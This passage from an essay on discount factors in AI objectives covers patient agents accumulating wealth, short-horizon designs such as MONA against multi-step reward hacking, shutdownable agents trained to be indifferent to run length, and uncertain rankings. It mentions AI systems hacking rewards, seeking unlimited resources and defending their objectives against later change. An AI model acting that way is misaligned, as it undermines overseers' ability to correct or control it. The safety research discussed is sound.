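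Automation could make this process more extreme. Trammell and Patel (2025) argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that the inequality created by saving has partly corrected itself in the past. As machines per worker increased, each machine became less valuable and each worker more valuable, so returns on capital fell and wages rose. If machines can do all the work, extra capital stays useful and almost all income goes to the owners of capital. Those who persistently save more then keep getting richer relative to everyone else.

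For example, an investor whose utility is the logarithm of spending, and whose only income comes from capital, does best to spend a share 1 − β of their wealth each year. If two such investors start with equal wealth and earn the same returns, the one with a β of 0.99 will be 2.8 times as rich as the one with a β of 0.98 after 100 years, and about 26,000 times as rich after 1,000. The less patient investor need not become poor, but will control a negligible share of their combined wealth.

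The same pressure could act on AI systems that own or manage wealth. A system with a γ of 0.99 per year would lose ground to one with 0.999, so strong discounting might disappear even if every system preserved its objective perfectly. This depends on several conditions:

- Patient agents must be able to keep what they save. Trammell and Patel argue that a global and highly progressive tax on capital or its income could contain the inequality, and that wars or careless heirs can also disperse fortunes.
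- Patience must last. A fortune stops growing so quickly if it passes to an heir or a successor system that spends more.
- New agents and public policy must not spread capital too widely. Bouché and Pakhnin (2025), in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, study an economy where new agents keep arriving without wealth. In some cases the most patient still own everything, but public debt, a tax on labour income or a subsidy for capital can end their monopoly.
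- Large owners must not hold back. An owner with enough capital to affect the market may save less to keep returns high. *Strategic Growth with Recursive Preferences* (2016) describes models with this kind of market power in which less patient agents also keep some capital.

Agents must also keep wanting more resources. In a 2026 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel suggested that selection would favour firms and AI systems with an unlimited desire for resources such as computing power. Philip Trammell agreed that someone who never tires of extra capital has reason to save more and will eventually hold most of the wealth. The economist Alex Imas replied that people usually reach a point where more wealth adds little, and that many great industrialists ended up building libraries. Trammell thought that a few people already want to accumulate without limit, and that death and wasteful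 heirs have so far kept them from taking over the economy.

This kind of selection works against bounded utility as well as discounting. An agent with the utility function U described earlier has almost nothing left to gain once it can support a hundred billion good lives, so it has little reason to keep investing in growth. An agent that values every extra life equally will invest indefinitely.

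Natural selection may preserve some impatience in humans because a child inherits only half of each parent's genes. Rogers, in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, calculates that if human time preferences are in evolutionary equilibrium, the long-term real interest rate should be ln 2 per generation, or about 2 per cent a year, which halves the weight of a benefit with each generation. An AI system that copies itself exactly passes on its whole objective, so this reason for impatience would not apply to it.

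Selection for patience also doesn't favor good values. In the extreme case, the winner saves everything and never spends anything on what it values, like Hutter's lazy agent. Small differences in patience may also take centuries to matter, while MacAskill thinks lock-in could come within decades of AGI. A single dominant institution faces no rival that could outcompete it by being more patient.

But lock-in among several powers might not stop the selection. MacAskill suggests that star systems may be so easy to defend that their first owners can keep them indefinitely, but those owners can still sell them. A star system that yields a reward of 1 every year, starting 1,000 years from now, is worth 0.0043 today to an agent with a γ of 0.99 and 368 to an agent with a γ of 0.999. The impatient agent would accept a price far below what the patient one would pay.

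### Short horizons chosen for safety

Some designers deliberately limit how far ahead an agent plans. For example, the MONA method of Farquhar and colleagues trains an agent on immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, to prevent reward hacking that takes several steps. A later payoff can't reward the earlier steps, so the agent gains nothing from preparing a scheme that the overseer doesn't understand. Designers still have to prevent reward hacking within a single step, which Farquhar and colleagues consider easier.

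An episode limit can serve the same purpose. An agent that cares only about this afternoon's rewards has no use for power it would gain next year. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) discuss a related proposal, a utility function that makes an agent prefer to shut down after a set time. They worry that there may be no duration both long enough for useful work and short enough for safety.

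One proposal is to make the agent neutral about how long it runs. It should have preferences between many pairs of histories of the same length, but none between histories of different lengths. Among histories of the same length, a discount factor can still make it prefer to finish tasks sooner.

They tested this with simple agents that collected coins on a grid. In one grid, a run ended after 4 steps unless the agent pressed a button that extended it to 8. The most valuable coin the agent could reach was worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. The training method divides the agent's reward by the most it could have earned in a run of that length, which removes the advantage of running longer. It then multiplies the result by

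λ^(N − (i − 1)/k)

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, N is the number of earlier runs of the same length, i is the number of the current run and k is the number of possible lengths. Suppose λ is 0.9 and both earlier runs were short. In the third run, the multiplier is 0.9 for a short run and about 1.11 for a long one, so variety pays. Since the agent can't tell which run it is in, its best policy is to choose each length at random with equal probability and then collect as much as it can. The trained agents learned to do roughly this, and they needed few extra runs compared with ordinary agents.

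Read as a ranking of futures, these preferences violate both completeness and Pareto. Suppose one run gives rewards of 1 and 1 before shutdown, and another gives 1, 1 and 1. If steps after shutdown count as 0, the longer run is better at the third step and worse at none, yet the agent doesn't prefer it. This lack of preference is sensible when deciding how long a machine should run, but it would be disastrous when deciding how long humanity should flourish. Those are separate decisions for an office assistant, but they may be the same decision for an agent that keeps a civilisation alive.

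Separate agents with short horizons can cause a similar problem. Suppose a government leaves dam maintenance to a series of agents, each with a one-year episode. A repair costs 1 this year and prevents a loss of 10 next year. No agent chooses the repair, because the benefit falls in its successor's episode. An overseer could reward the repair, as in MONA, but then the overseer's horizon determines how the government treats the future. If the overseer is also an AI system, its own defaults matter.

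These designs have one advantage over long-horizon agents. An agent that cares about nothing after its episode ends has no reason to defend its objective after that point, so people can change the setting later if they notice the need and still have the power to do it.

### Alternatives to a silent default

Designers could build uncertainty into the objective. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that high-stakes systems should not have a complete ranking of outcomes. His examples come from population ethics, where plausible principles together imply that one population is better than a second, the second is better than a third, and so on back to the first. He proposes either leaving some pairs of outcomes unranked or giving a probability that one is better than the other.

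Lauwers's contradiction about infinite streams can illustrate both approaches. Let a be (1, 0, 1, 0, ...), b be (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) and c be (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...). Fairness between times suggests that b is at least as good as a and, together with stationarity, that a is at least as good as c. But Pareto requires c to be better than b.

An agent that leaves pairs unranked must leave at least two of these three unranked. If it accepted the first two comparisons and left only b and c unranked, transitivity would make b at least as good as c. An agent that uses probabilities can't be nearly certain of all three comparisons. In every complete ranking at least one of them is false, so their probabilities of being false add up to at least 1, and at least one of those probabilities is 1/3 or more. Eckersley proves a general version of this limit for cycles of any length.

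He also conjectures, without offering a proof, that powerful agents with uncertain objectives would be less inclined to disempower others than agents certain of what is best. Learning the objective from people doesn't avoid the problem, because the result may still be a complete ranking. He adds that learning from people alive now could lead to principles such as the dictatorship of the present.

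The main difficulty is that an uncertain agent still has to act. Eckersley's suggestions include doing nothing, asking a person, choosing at random, treating the unranked options as equal, and doing more research, but he considers none of them ideal. Suppose an agent gives a 99 per cent probability to the view that γ should be 0.99 per year and 1 per cent to the view that all times count equally. It can take either a reward of 1 now or a reward of 1 per year for a million years, starting in 1,000 years. The delayed rewards are worth 0.0043 on the first view and a million on the second. An agent that follows the more probable view takes the immediate reward. An agent that averages the two values, weighted by probability, values the delayed rewards at about 10,000, so it waits. Someone has to choose between these rules, and in this example that choice affects the decision more than the probabilities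 do.

Another option is to leave the question to later reflection. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could be stable against all but a few approved sources of change, such as democratic votes or moral argument. People could then revise a default as they learned more. But the institution has to decide how long to wait and how much to save in the meantime. With a γ of 0.99, postponing an endless constant benefit by 69 years halves its value, so an institution that discounts at this rate would want a quick decision. An institution that cares only about the long-run average loses nothing by any finite delay, and might deliberate forever.

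Developers could also publish the discount factor, the length of a step, the end of the episode, any ceiling on value and the rule for options the system can't rank, with a reason for each. Later developers could then distinguish settings chosen to make an algorithm converge from settings defended on ethical grounds. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to adopt a disputed ethical principle explicitly while there is so much uncertainty and so little political agreement. That is a good reason not to make any choice permanent. But developers who leave a default unstated also adopt a principle, and it is harder for others to criticise if they don't know about it.

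An open statement could include a date for reviewing the setting. A review would help only with decisions that people can still reverse. For example, if an agent with a γ of 0.99 sells a distant star system in its tenth year, correcting γ in the eleventh will not undo the sale.
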